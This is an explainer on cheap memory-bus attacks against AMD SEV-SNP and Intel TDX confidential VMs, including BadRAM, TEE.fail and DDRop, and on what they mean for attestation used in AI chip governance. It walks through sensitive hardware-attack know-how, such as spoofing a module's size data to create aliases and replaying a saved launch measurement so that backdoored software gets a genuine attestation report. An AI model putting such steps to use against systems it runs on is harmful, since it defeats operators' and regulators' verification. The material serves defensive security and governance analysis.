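# Cheap memory-bus attacks on AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX, and what they mean for GPU attestation and AI chip governance

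## Confidential virtual machines, attestation and the physical attacker

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including the machine's operating system. Servers use TEEs to run confidential virtual machines (confidential VMs), which let a customer run a complete virtual computer on someone else's hardware without letting the hardware's operator read or alter what happens inside. AMD's technology for this is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. Between December 2024 and September 2026, academic researchers broke the protections of both, using devices that cost roughly $10 to $1,000 and sit on or beside the server's memory modules.

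*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes a trusted execution environment (TEE) as a way to separate running a chip, securing it and controlling the data. A cloud company such as Microsoft runs the chip, a manufacturer such as Intel secures it, and the customer controls the data. The chip can also sign a statement about the software it started, which the customer can check remotely. Such statements interest people who want to govern AI, because they might let an outsider confirm what a company's machines are running without being stationed in its data centre.

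### What a hypervisor can see, and how the chipmakers took it away

A cloud server usually runs many customers' virtual machines at once under a hypervisor, the program that divides the processor and memory among them. An ordinary hypervisor has complete access to these machines, called its guests. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, a technical primer by Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), it can read and write any region of memory, pause or copy a running machine, and inspect the processor's registers whenever a guest stops. The guest's operating system translates each program's addresses into what it treats as physical addresses, and the hypervisor then translates those into real locations in the memory chips. The hypervisor therefore also decides which piece of memory the guest gets when it reads a given address.

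Cloud companies have long restrained their own staff with measures such as background checks and access audits, but these leave the hypervisor's access unchanged. SEV-SNP removes that access, starting with encryption. The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the CPU die, generates a random key for each virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller over a connection the hypervisor cannot reach. Data stays readable inside the CPU package, and the controller encrypts it on the way out to the memory modules, so a hypervisor that reads a guest's private memory gets ciphertext. The hardware also encrypts the guest's registers each time the guest pauses.

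Encryption alone does not stop the hypervisor from tampering with encrypted memory. It could change which page of memory an address maps to, restore an old copy of a page (replay), make two guest addresses share one page (aliasing), or overwrite a page with junk. AMD addresses this with the Reverse Map Table, which holds a 16-byte entry for every 4-kilobyte page. The entry records which virtual machine owns the page, at what guest address it should appear, and whether the guest has accepted it.

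To switch the page behind address A, the hypervisor has to register a new page for A, and the hardware clears the "accepted" mark whenever the hypervisor changes an entry. When the guest next reads A, the CPU finds an unaccepted page and raises an exception. Because the guest had already accepted A, the exception is evidence that its memory has been moved, and the guest should stop. AMD (2020), in the white paper that introduced SEV-SNP, states the aim as a rule that a virtual machine reading a private page must get either the value it last wrote or an exception.

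The Reverse Map Table governs requests that pass through the CPU, and its entries contain nothing about the data in a page. A hypervisor can't put old ciphertext back into a page because it has to write through the CPU, which blocks the write. The table doesn't constrain a device on the wires between the CPU and a memory module, because the device makes no request to the CPU.

TDX has the same features under other names. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga et al., 2023) lists encrypted memory and CPU state, integrity protection and remote attestation, assuming that the host platform is untrustworthy. "Host" means the server's CPU, memory and system software, not any GPUs attached to it. Intel calls a confidential VM a trust domain. Trusted Intel firmware, called the TDX module, manages the guest's final address translation and keeps the translation tables encrypted in memory, so the hypervisor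 can request changes to them but cannot write to them directly.

TDX attestation depends on SGX, an older Intel TEE released in 2015. SGX protects part of one application, called an enclave, whereas TDX protects a whole virtual machine. The TDX module can produce a report about a trust domain, but only software on the same CPU can check that report. An SGX enclave written by Intel, the quoting enclave, therefore checks the report locally and signs it again in a form that anyone can verify, called a quote. A key unique to each CPU, the provisioning certification key (PCK), certifies the quoting enclave's signing key, and Intel certifies the PCK. This means an attacker who extracts the right secret from SGX can sign quotes about TDX machines too.

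### One attestation from launch to decision

Attestation is signed evidence from a chip about its identity and the software it started. The verifier is the party that checks this evidence, which may be a customer, auditor, regulator or treaty body. Without attestation, an operator could run a customer's workload with no protection and claim it was protected. Asad and colleagues describe the procedure for SEV-SNP as follows.

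At launch the hypervisor hands over the virtual machine's initial contents page by page: firmware, operating system kernel, start-up settings and the initial state of the processor. The Secure Processor keeps a running fingerprint of what it receives, using SHA-384, a standard hash function. For each page it computes

new digest = SHA-384(old digest, hash of the page's contents, page address, page type, permissions)

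Each digest includes the one before it, so changing a single byte, the pages' load order or their addresses changes the final value, which is the measurement. The measurement doesn't cover anything the machine loads later, such as files on a disk or code from the network.

Once the guest is running, it requests a report from the Secure Processor over an encrypted channel and can include 64 bytes of its choosing. These often contain a random number sent by the verifier, which shows that the report is new. They can also contain a hash of the public key for the guest's network connection, which shows that the connection ends inside this virtual machine. The Secure Processor adds the measurement, firmware versions and policy flags, then signs the report with a key it derives from secrets fused into the chip during manufacture.

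The verifier now needs a reason to trust that key. AMD publishes a certificate for each chip's key. It signs that certificate with an intermediate key for the processor family, and certifies the intermediate key with its root key. A careful verifier keeps its own copy of the root certificate, because an attacker on the network could otherwise supply a false one. It also checks that AMD has not revoked any certificate in the chain.

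A valid signature shows only that the report came from genuine AMD hardware, so the verifier also checks that the measurement matches the expected value, debug mode is off, the firmware is recent enough, and the random number is the one it sent. Knowing the expected measurement requires someone to have built the same software beforehand and obtained a byte-for-byte identical result. If everything matches, the verifier acts on the report, typically by releasing a decryption key or, in a governance setting, by recording that the machine runs what its owner declared. TDX follows the same sequence, but the quoting enclave signs the report and the certificate chain runs through the PCK to Intel's root.

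Asad and colleagues acknowledge that a measurement identifies code but does not show whether the code is any good, and that a report made at launch cannot show that nobody has since broken into the guest. Attestation also depends on the signing key staying secret. Keysight (2025) explains that each SGX CPU has its own key, so a leak exposes only that CPU's identity, but a verifier cannot tell that a quote came from a stolen key. The thief can then sign quotes about any software, running anywhere.

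An attestation report also doesn't show where the machine is or who can open its case, which matters a great deal for governance. Such custody evidence has to come from somewhere else. The report normally includes an identifier for the chip, but AMD offers cloud companies an alternative signing key that leaves out even that.

### Where the vendors drew the line

A threat model lists the attackers that a product should withstand. In its 2020 threat model, AMD treats the hypervisor, host firmware, device drivers, other virtual machines and plug-in devices as malicious and possibly working together. The model covers physical attacks much less fully. AMD counts on encryption to defeat someone who removes memory chips and reads them offline, but places attacks on the memory bus of a running machine out of scope. The memory bus is the set of wires, with its protocol, that connects the CPU to its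 memory modules. AMD calls these bus attacks "very complex" and says they need "a significant level of local access and resources".

Both companies have kept to that position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), a bulletin on the TEE.fail attack, announces no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* announces no mitigation for another attack, for the same reason. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves the company's earlier out-of-scope statement unchanged. After BadRAM, however, AMD added a start-up check for aliased memory, and the attestation report shows whether the check ran.

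Software attacks still occur, and AMD treats them differently from physical attacks. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes one that reroutes the Secure Processor's memory traffic to a device the attacker controls, so that critical protections are never set up. A malicious hypervisor can then read and modify guest memory and forge attestation reports. AMD's standard counts this as a defect but does not count a successful memory-bus attack as one, so buyers cannot count on a patch for a memory-bus attack.

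In practice, the buyer has to trust the data centre's physical security. The company that owns a cloud server usually also runs its hypervisor, and Asad and colleagues point out that the threat model trusts this company with the hardware but not with the software. Google (2023), in its security review of TDX, promises customers privacy from Google even if Google has full control of the host's control mechanisms, and the examples it gives are software. Relying on physical security is reasonable for a large cloud. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a September paper on defences, observes that the attacks it targets require someone to install a device on the machine, so closely guarded data centres resist them better.

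Schneier objects to the exclusion, writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." He is wrong about the documented threat model, since AMD had put the exclusion in a table five years earlier, but he has a better case about what buyers had been led to expect. AMD's Brijesh Singh, in *SEV-SNP Overview*, recommended the technology for "any scenario where the hosting environment cannot be trusted", and RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a guide to AI security, repeats one vendor's claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access".

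### Five attacks in two years

The exclusion relied on the attacks being difficult, and they have become easier. Earlier researchers estimated that equipment for tapping a memory bus cost around $170,000. Most of the newer attacks use an interposer, a small board between a memory module and its socket that can observe or alter the signals. The newest servers use DDR5 memory, the successor to DDR4.

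- December 2024, BadRAM: tampering with the configuration chip on a memory module opens SEV-SNP's encrypted memory, for under $10 in equipment according to the researchers' page, *Rogue Memory*.
- October 2025, Battering RAM: a $50 DDR4 interposer behaves normally at start-up and later redirects protected addresses, as The Hacker News (2025) reported.
- October 2025, WireTap: a passive DDR4 interposer records encrypted traffic, from which the researchers built a dictionary linking ciphertext to its contents and attacked SGX.
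- October 2025, TEE.fail: a passive DDR5 interposer costing under $1,000 yields keys from TDX and SEV-SNP, in some cases the attestation keys of fully updated machines, in the account of The Hacker News.
- September 2026, DDRop: an interposer discards chosen writes to DDR5 memory, so that the CPU reads old data as current, at a cost that The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) puts at under $200.

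These attacks are possible because the encryption is deterministic and lacks freshness. Deterministic encryption always gives the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address under the same key. Freshness is a guarantee that memory returns the latest value written.

### When the owner is the suspect

An attacker needs more than physical access. TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system kernel, and DDRop requires control of its system software. In DDRop, the attacker needs one brief visit to fit the interposer, and the rest of the attack runs in software. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists the people who might get physical access: rogue technicians and contractors, someone who tampers with equipment in transit, and authorities that compel access. In a commercial cloud, most of these people are intruders whom the company has good reason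 to keep out.

The vendors' threat model assumes that the verifier can trust whoever holds the hardware, but sometimes the owner is the party being checked. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) describes trusted computing as a way to settle disputes in which an organisation claims to run one program and others suspect it of running another. For example, an AI company might tell a regulator which model its servers run, or a government might assure a treaty partner that its chips are not training a new model. Such an owner chooses the hypervisor, employs the guards, can keep a server open on a bench for a month, and can ruin a few machines while learning how to attack them.

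GPUs do most of the computing in AI, but NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing relies on a confidential VM on the host CPU, so a false statement about the host can undermine what a verifier concludes about the GPU. TEE.fail demonstrated this connection. SecurityWeek reports that attestation keys taken from the CPU side can be used to compromise NVIDIA's system, and the researchers say that an attacker could then run AI workloads with no TEE protection. For AI governance, the question is whether a chip owner could defeat a scheme that relies on this evidence, using a device that costs no more than about $1,000 on its own servers in its own building.

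## How server memory is encrypted and what the encryption leaves out

Server processors encrypt memory with AES, a standard cipher that uses a secret key to turn each 16-byte block of data into 16 bytes that look random. AES alone would leak patterns, because a page of zeros would become the same 16 bytes repeated, and anyone who saw the ciphertext could pick out the empty pages. Chipmakers therefore mix each block's address into its encryption, so that the same data looks different at different addresses.

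### From address to ciphertext

Intel uses a mode of AES called XTS, which is better known from disk encryption. The processor moves memory in 64-byte units called cache lines, and the memory controller treats each line as four separate 16-byte blocks. It holds two secret keys, K1 and K2, and writes a block of data P in four steps:

1. It encrypts the physical address under K2. The result is a 16-byte value T, called the tweak, which it adjusts so that each of the four blocks gets its own.
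2. It XORs P with T. XOR compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ, so XORing with the same value twice restores the original.
3. It encrypts the result under K1.
4. It XORs that with T again and sends the outcome, C, to the memory module.

In one line:

C = E_K1(P xor T) xor T

To read the block, the controller works out T from the address again and runs the steps backwards:

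P = D_K1(C xor T) xor T

The tweak stops an attacker from moving ciphertext around. If someone copies C to another address, the controller decrypts it with a different T and gets garbage (Intel, 2022). In *Shadows in Cipher Spaces*, Peng, Li and Zhang found a small flaw in the tweak used by CSV, the equivalent technology from the Chinese chipmaker Hygon. The tweak repeats within a 64-byte line, so equal blocks in that line can give equal ciphertext.

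The formula contains no counter, random number or timestamp. K1 and K2 stay the same for as long as the virtual machine runs, and T depends only on K2 and the address, so the same data P at the same address always gives the same ciphertext C. TEE.fail (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) illustrates this with a test that writes all zeros to an address, then all ones, then all zeros again, while watching the memory bus. On TDX the first and third ciphertexts are identical, whereas randomised encryption would produce three unrelated ones.

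Intel (2026), in a technical paper on its memory protections, calls the method a "codebook" and acknowledges that someone who watches the bus for long enough can build a dictionary for each address. A 16-byte block has 2^128 possible values, too many for a complete dictionary, but many blocks in a real program only ever hold a handful of values, which a short dictionary can cover. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered keys this way. Intel suggests that programmers mix random values into sensitive data, but warns that doing so once only makes the dictionary longer. The random part has to change on every write, which takes extra storage.

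AMD's encryption has the same general form. According to Asad and colleagues, AMD's Milan processors use AES with a 128-bit key in XEX mode, while Genoa and later processors can use XTS mode with a 256-bit key, and a customer can require the latter when launching a virtual machine. XTS adds to XEX a way of handling data that doesn't fill whole blocks. Wilke, Wichelmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *SEVurity* that memory always arrives in whole blocks, so the two modes are equivalent for memory encryption.

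The main difference the researchers found was in the tweak. First-generation EPYC server chips computed it by XORing together fixed 16-byte constants, one for each address bit that was 1, instead of encrypting the address under a second key. (The earliest of these chips also skipped the final XOR in the formula.) This method takes little computation, but its output has too much structure. Each constant repeated a 4-byte pattern, leaving at most 32 unpredictable bits out of 128, and the researchers could work one out in about 30 minutes. Once they had the constants, they could move ciphertext between addresses, correct for the change of tweak, and so plant their own code inside a running virtual machine.

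Those results predate SEV-SNP, whose Reverse Map Table now stops the hypervisor from writing to a guest's pages, and they don't show how later chips compute the tweak. Encryption is still deterministic if the tweak depends only on the address, so writing the same data to the same address gives the same ciphertext. AMD's newer processors can hide ciphertext from other software on the machine, but Chuang and colleagues still read it off the bus.

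### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

Memory protection can offer three guarantees. Confidentiality means an outsider cannot learn the data. Integrity means the processor detects if someone has altered it. Freshness also guarantees that the data is the latest version the processor wrote.

Suppose a virtual machine records a contractor's permission in one block of memory. On Monday it writes "ACCESS = ALLOWED", which is exactly 16 characters, and the controller sends out ciphertext A. On Tuesday the contractor leaves, the machine writes "ACCESS = REVOKED" at the same address, and ciphertext B replaces A.

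If an attacker on the memory bus flipped a bit of B, AES would scramble the whole block and the machine would read 16 bytes of junk. It might then crash, but Wilke and colleagues stress that encryption of this kind has no reliable way to detect the tampering. Copying ciphertext from elsewhere in memory would also produce junk. But an attacker who recorded A on Monday can put it back at its own address without breaking AES or learning any key. The controller then uses the same keys and the same T as before and decrypts A to "ACCESS = ALLOWED".

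The usual remedy for tampering is a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that the processor computes from the data with a secret key and stores beside the data. When the processor reads the data back, it recomputes the tag and compares the two. This check catches a flipped bit, but it misses old ciphertext if the attacker also restores the old tag. A valid tag is evidence only that the processor wrote this data at this address at some point. *SecScale* (2024), a design for server TEEs, notes that the processor therefore can't tell a current value and tag from a pair it wrote in the past.

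SEV-SNP's Reverse Map Table blocks memory replay by a hypervisor, which is what Asad and colleagues mean when they list replay protection among its features. The encryption itself doesn't check whether data is current, so a device on the memory bus can still put old data back.

### How client SGX kept memory fresh

Intel once sold processors that gave all three guarantees. Gueron (2016), in *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors*, describes the engine behind the first version of SGX, made for personal computers. It gives every cache line a 56-bit counter, called a version, which advances whenever the processor writes to the line. The engine encrypts by XORing the data with a mask:

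C = P xor AES_K(address, version)

The version number changes on every write, which changes the mask, so writing zeros twice produces two different ciphertexts. This prevents an attacker from building a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to plaintexts. The engine also computes a 56-bit MAC from the ciphertext, the address and the version number, so an old MAC fails the check after the version number changes.

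But there are far too many versions to keep inside the CPU, so they sit in ordinary memory, where an attacker could restore an old version along with the old data and tag. Gueron's solution is an integrity tree, a relative of the hash tree, in which each node is used to verify the nodes below it. The engine packs eight versions into one cache line and protects that line with its own tag, which depends on a counter one level up. Eight of those counters share a line protected in the same way, and the pattern repeats up to the top level, the root, which occupies 4 kilobytes of storage inside the processor.

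When the contractor's permission changed on Tuesday, the engine would have advanced the version for that block and every counter on the path above it, including one in the root. If an attacker restores the old data, tag and version, they no longer match the counter at the next level. Restoring that level as well moves the mismatch up to the one above. To remove the final mismatch, the attacker would have to change the root counter, which is inside the CPU and out of reach.

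When the engine detects a mismatch, it drops the data and locks the memory controller, which hangs the machine until a restart creates new keys. An attacker could still guess a tag and restart after each failure, but Gueron estimated that a successful forgery would take about two million years on average, even if each attempt took only one millisecond.

All this takes memory and time. In the standard configuration, SGX reserved 128 MB, of which programs could use 96 MB. To read one cache line and check it all the way up the tree, the engine fetched six lines from memory: the data, its tag, its version and three levels of tree. A small cache inside the engine often cut this to two. Gueron measured a slowdown of 2.2% to 14%, averaging 5.5%, on a Go-playing program that fitted entirely inside the protected memory. Arm, whose processor designs compete with Intel's, reported a 25% performance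 penalty and a 26.7% memory overhead in 2019 slides. The memory overhead is close to that of Gueron's layout, where the versions, tags and tree equal about 27% of the usable memory. The performance figures differ more, as expected, because the slowdown depends heavily on how often a program misses the cache.

### What a terabyte would cost

*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025) explains why Intel gave this up on servers. All four authors work at Intel, which first published the paper in 2021. Intel originally expected applications to put only a small, sensitive part of themselves in an enclave. But cloud customers had begun to put whole applications there, and they wanted to run them on machines with several processors and a lot of memory.

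A designer can enlarge the tree in two ways. One is to keep its depth and store a bigger root inside the processor, but the root then grows in step with the memory. Gueron's root is about 1/32,768 of the usable memory, so a terabyte would need some 32 MB of on-chip storage in place of 4 kilobytes. The other is to add levels. Each new level covers eight times as much memory and adds one more fetch to a full check. Starting from Gueron's six fetches for 96 MB, the count for a protected size M is roughly

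fetches = 6 + log8(M / 96 MB), with the logarithm rounded up

| Protected memory | Levels of counters held in memory | Cache lines fetched for a full check |
|---|---|---|
| 96 MB | 4 | 6 |
| 512 MB | 5 | 7 |
| 48 GB | 7 | 9 |
| 1 TB | 9 | 11 |

These are worst cases for a read. A write takes more work because the engine has to check the old values before it updates them. The number of fetches grows slowly with memory size, not quite doubling for about 11,000 times as much memory. But the engine's cache would hold a much smaller share of the counters, so long walks would become more common, and every extra fetch would use memory bandwidth that the program also needs. Storage for tags and counters grows in proportion to the protected data, so at Arm's 26.7%, a terabyte of data would need around 270 GB more.

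Intel removed the tree, which left only a small delay for encryption on each memory access. Chuang and colleagues report that encrypted memory grew from 512 MB to 1 TB as a result. Johnson and colleagues' comparison shows that server SGX still resists software attacks but has lost integrity and replay protection against hardware attacks. Its encryption keeps data confidential only if an attacker sees the ciphertext once and not while the data is changing. *SecScale* credits server SGX with integrity through MACs, but Johnson and colleagues give Intel's own account, which is the better authority on its product.

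### TDX's two integrity modes

TDX uses the same XTS encryption and adds one of two forms of integrity checking. Neither brings back the counters.

In TDX's default integrity mode, logical integrity, the hardware keeps one extra bit for each cache line. It sets the bit to 1 when a trust domain (a TDX virtual machine) or the TDX module writes the line under a private key, and to 0 when ordinary software writes it. If a hypervisor overwrites a trust domain's line, the bit changes to 0, and when the trust domain next reads the line, the hardware returns a fixed pattern marked as "poison", which signals an error. The hardware also returns a fixed pattern when outside software reads a private line, so that software never sees the ciphertext. The bit records the kind of key last used to write the line, but it isn't computed from the line's contents.

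Cryptographic integrity adds a MAC for each line. Intel gives the MAC's length as 28 bits in one place and 29 in another, about half the length of the old SGX MAC. The processor stores it in bits that server memory provides for error correction, so it travels with the data and adds no memory traffic, but error correction is weaker. The MAC lets the processor detect a line that someone has altered on the bus or moved to another address. It also helps against Rowhammer, a software attack that flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows.

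Intel computes this MAC from the ciphertext, the tweak, a secret key and a few status bits, including the ownership bit. None of these changes just because the processor has written to the line again, so an old line passes every check if it comes back with its old ownership bit and MAC. The old contents also pass if a new write never arrives and they stay in place, which is how DDRop works. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that cryptographic integrity would only stop tampering between different keys. Intel states in its paper that neither mode protects against physical replay.

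The table below shows how each technology protects against an attacker on the memory bus. The entries for SGX and TDX come from Intel's papers, and those for SEV-SNP follow *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025). The SEV-SNP confidentiality entry is qualified because AMD's encryption is also deterministic.

| Technology | Confidentiality | Integrity | Freshness |
|---|---|---|---|
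| Client SGX | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Server SGX, as introduced in 2021 | Only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once | No | No |
| TDX, logical integrity | Partial | No | No |
| TDX, cryptographic integrity | Partial | Partial | No |
| SEV-SNP | Partial | No | No |

### Making freshness affordable

Researchers have been trying for years to shrink the integrity tree. One approach uses smaller counters so that more fit in each line. With 64 counters per line instead of eight, a terabyte would need five levels of counters instead of nine, and a full check would take seven fetches. But smaller counters run out sooner, and the processor then has to re-encrypt all the data that shares them. Another approach, which TDX already uses, keeps the tags in the error-correction bits and saves one more fetch.

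In *Baobab Merkle Tree for Efficient Secure Memory*, Thomas, Workneh and colleagues reduce the storage an integrity tree needs by keeping frequently used counter values in a table on the chip. They report that their tree takes between a half and a quarter of the space of a standard design, the Bonsai Merkle Tree, with no loss of speed. This is a useful saving, but a server using their design would still lose time walking the tree in memory, compared with a server that has no integrity tree.

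Processors built for AI have the same overhead. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) calls the overhead of checking "nontrivial", because each check has to fetch tags and several levels of tree from outside the chip. The BadRAM researchers see two principled solutions: strong cryptography of the kind client SGX had, which they say Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned, or memory built so closely into the processor that nobody can get between the two. The second option limits how much memory a server can have and makes it hard to change later. Freshness is therefore possible in principle for large memories, and client SGX shipped with it for a small one, but no published design has yet been shown to provide it for large memories with an overhead that server makers will accept.

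Any such design would also require new chips. Intel can change some of a processor's behaviour after sale by updating its microcode, the low-level instructions inside the CPU, but Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them no microcode update can change the memory encryption engine in current processors. Intel's public notice on TEE.fail doesn't mention microcode, but the claim is plausible because the engine is a circuit in the direct path between the processor and its memory. The Battering RAM researchers likewise told SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update could fix their attack. Servers already in data centres will keep this form of encryption until their owners replace them.

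## Making two addresses share one memory cell

Freshness matters only if someone can put old ciphertext back into memory. On SEV-SNP, the Reverse Map Table stops the hypervisor from putting it back. In December 2024, researchers from KU Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham published BadRAM, which bypasses the table with about $10 of equipment and no device on the memory bus. The attacker changes a few bytes of configuration data on a memory module once, then does the rest in software.

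### A module that claims twice its size

Each memory module has a serial presence detect (SPD) chip that stores the module's size, speed and layout. When a server starts, its BIOS (the start-up firmware) reads this data and configures the CPU's memory controller to match. *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures* (Wilke, 2025), a doctoral thesis that reprints the BadRAM paper, explains that the data is not authenticated, so the system cannot detect changes to it. The BadRAM researchers made the chip report one more address bit than the module uses, which doubles the module's apparent size.

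Suppose a module has eight cells, numbered 0 to 7. Three address bits are enough to pick one. If the SPD chip claims sixteen cells, the CPU sends four bits:

| Address the CPU sends | Bits the module uses | Cell reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0101 (5) | 101 | 5 |
| 1101 (13) | 101 | 5 |

The module ignores the leftmost bit, which the researchers call a "ghost" bit. Addresses 5 and 13 therefore reach the same cell, although the CPU treats them as separate. For a module with 2^n cells that claims twice as many,

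cell = address mod 2^n

so every cell has two addresses, 2^n apart.

Real memory controllers spread neighbouring addresses across different parts of memory for speed, so the distance between two aliases isn't always this regular. On two Intel test machines, the ghost bit matched a single bit of the physical address. On the AMD server, memory was split into several chunks, each with its own rule for matching aliases. The researchers therefore wrote a tool that writes a marker to one address and searches for it at all the others. The search takes minutes, according to *Rogue Memory*, and an attacker needs to run it only once for a given set of modules. The researchers also had to keep the operating system out of the half of memory that didn't exist, since anything it wrote there would have overwritten real data.

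The attacker needs to handle the module once, which a data-centre employee or someone in the supply chain could do. The change adds no hardware and leaves no physical trace. Under the industry standard, manufacturers should write-protect the size data, but a person holding the module must be able to remove the protection. Wilke and the other researchers examined 24 modules and found the protection switched on in 22. The other two, both desktop modules from Corsair, were unprotected, so an administrator might be able to rewrite their size data without touching the machine, but they didn't fit the researchers' test servers. A large module may have no spare address bit for the attack to use, but a server has many memory slots and the attack needs only one altered module.

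### Getting past the Reverse Map Table

The Reverse Map Table has an entry for each page address, and the CPU looks up the address used in each request. In the toy example, suppose a confidential VM owns address 5 and the hypervisor owns address 13. If the hypervisor tries to write to address 5, the CPU finds that the page belongs to the guest and blocks the write. If it writes to address 13, the CPU finds the hypervisor's own entry and allows the write, which lands in cell 5. System software on AMD machines can also skip encryption for an address, so the bytes arrive as the hypervisor supplied them. When the guest next reads address 5, its entry is unchanged, so the CPU allows the read and decrypts whatever the cell now contains.

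The hypervisor can use this to write random bytes, which the guest reads as junk. An attacker can exploit junk in the right place, for instance to make cryptographic code miscalculate. The hypervisor can also write back ciphertext it saved earlier, but only at the original address and in the same VM, and the guest will read the old data as if it were current.

The Reverse Map Table itself was even more exposed, because AMD leaves it unencrypted in ordinary memory and relies on the CPU to block writes to it. With an alias, the hypervisor can edit the entries directly. To swap two of a guest's pages, it changes its own address-translation tables and then makes the matching change in the Reverse Map Table. The "accepted" marks stay in place, so the guest gets no exception. The researchers demonstrated such a swap on their AMD server.

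Page swaps had already badly compromised earlier versions of AMD's technology. In SEVered, an attack published in 2018, the hypervisor combined them with an ordinary service inside the guest, such as a web server. When the server was about to send a page of a file, the hypervisor swapped in a page that held a secret. The CPU decrypted the secret as usual when the server read it, and the server sent it over the network. AMD designed the Reverse Map Table to stop attacks of this kind. It intended the rule that a guest reads back the last value it wrote to apply even when the host moves a page to disk or a whole VM to another server. Wilke and colleagues conclude that BadRAM in effect turns SEV-SNP back into SEV-ES, the previous version, which had no such table.

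### Substituting the launch measurement

These attacks also affect AMD's attestation. Each chip signs its reports with a versioned chip endorsement key (VCEK), the last key in AMD's certificate chain. The Secure Processor derives this key from the chip's secret and its firmware's version numbers, so a firmware update changes the key. A machine running old firmware should therefore be unable to sign as if it were running the new version.

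Some attacks on this chain target the key. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren, Jacob and colleagues, 2021) describes how an attacker can briefly disturb the Secure Processor's supply voltage to run code on it and extract key material. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the secret used to derive the VCEK from a Milan processor using software alone. BadRAM changes the measurement before the chip signs it, without extracting any keys.

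It can do so because the Secure Processor stores the measurement off the chip, in a page of ordinary memory called the guest context, which it encrypts with its own key. The hypervisor supplies this page and so knows its address, but the Reverse Map Table is meant to stop the hypervisor from writing to it afterwards. Each VM gets a new memory key, but the Secure Processor uses the same key for every guest context until the server restarts. Ciphertext saved from one launch therefore remains valid in the next if it is written back to the same address.

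The attack proceeds in four steps:

1. The customer supplies a VM image, A. The hypervisor launches it unaltered, and the Secure Processor writes the encrypted measurement of A into the guest context. The hypervisor copies this ciphertext and abandons the launch.
2. The hypervisor adds a backdoor to the image, producing B, and launches B with its guest context at the same address. The Secure Processor correctly measures B.
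3. Before the launch finishes, the hypervisor uses the alias to write the saved ciphertext over the new one.
4. The Secure Processor decrypts the guest context, finds the measurement of A, and uses it for B.

AMD gives customers two ways to check a measurement, and the substitution defeats both. A customer can send the expected value in advance, in a signed "identity block", and the Secure Processor will refuse to start a VM that doesn't match. A customer can also request a report once the VM is running. In both cases the Secure Processor uses the measurement stored in the guest context. The resulting report has a genuine signature, valid certificates and the verifier's own random number, but its measurement is of software that isn't running.

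The researchers carried out the full attack on an AMD EPYC 7313P server with one altered DDR4 module. Their VM used a common design in which a small environment starts first, proves its identity to the customer, receives a key over an encrypted connection, and uses the key to unlock the main disk. The researchers added code to the small environment that passed the disk key to the hypervisor. The customer's software would still receive the expected measurement and send the key as usual. The customer can't inspect the small environment after the main system has started, so they couldn't find the backdoor then.

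An AI company that wanted to mislead a regulator could use the same method to obtain a valid report for the software it had declared while running different software.

AMD's bulletin *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, published the same day as the attack, rates the flaw's severity at 5.3 out of 10. The score is based on a high impact on integrity and none on confidentiality. That fits the first step, overwriting memory, but is hard to reconcile with an attack that ends with the hypervisor obtaining the customer's disk key.

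### Why TDX and server SGX resisted

The researchers also tried the altered modules on Intel's TEEs. The table shows what they could do to the ciphertext in protected memory. For SEV-SNP, it shows what was possible before AMD's fix.

| Technology | Read | Overwrite | Replay | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEV-SNP | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Client SGX | Yes | No | No | Counters and integrity tree |
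| Server SGX | No | No | No | Ownership bit and alias check |
| TDX | No | No | No | Ownership bit and alias check |

They couldn't test CCA, Arm's equivalent, because no hardware was available, but its design documents suggest that it needs an alias check too.

Client SGX detected every change, but it still leaked which 64-byte lines an enclave wrote. Every write changes the ciphertext, so an attacker can compare the ciphertext before and after to tell which line the enclave has just written. Researchers had previously obtained this kind of information with a far more expensive interposer, which also revealed which lines the enclave read.

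Intel expected aliasing to become a problem when it removed the integrity tree from its server chips. Johnson and colleagues consider two cases. In the first, ordinary software outside the protected memory has an address that reaches a protected cell. The ownership bit protects against this because the memory module stores it beside the data, so a read returns the bit whichever address the software uses. Entries in AMD's Reverse Map Table are tied to addresses rather than to the cells behind them. When Wilke and the other researchers read an enclave's memory through an alias on a Xeon server with SGX, they got only zeros.

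In the second case, both addresses lie inside protected memory. A malicious enclave could then use its own address to reach another enclave's data. The ownership bit would look correct because both accesses come from enclaves. Johnson and colleagues write that "there is no hardware we can add" to catch this while the machine is running. Trusted firmware therefore checks for such aliases once, at start-up, and keeps SGX off if it finds any.

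The tests were consistent with this account. When the researchers enlarged the SGX region until it contained aliases, the server did not start. A newer Xeon server with DDR5 memory started, but neither TDX nor SGX would run on it with one altered module or several. Intel has not published how its check searches the memory, so these experiments are the best public evidence that it works.

### How an alias check works, and AMD's version

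The simplest alias check would write to each memory location and see whether any other location changed, but this takes too long on a large server. Wilke and colleagues describe a faster method that tests each address bit separately. The firmware writes a random value to one address, then reads a second address that differs only in the bit under test. If the same value comes back, the module is ignoring that bit.

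On the eight-cell module that reports sixteen, the firmware might write a random value to 0000 and then read 1000. Both addresses reach cell 0, so the read returns that value and reveals the ghost bit. A 64 GB module has about a billion 64-byte lines, but numbering them takes only 30 bits, so around 30 such tests, one per bit, could replace a billion.

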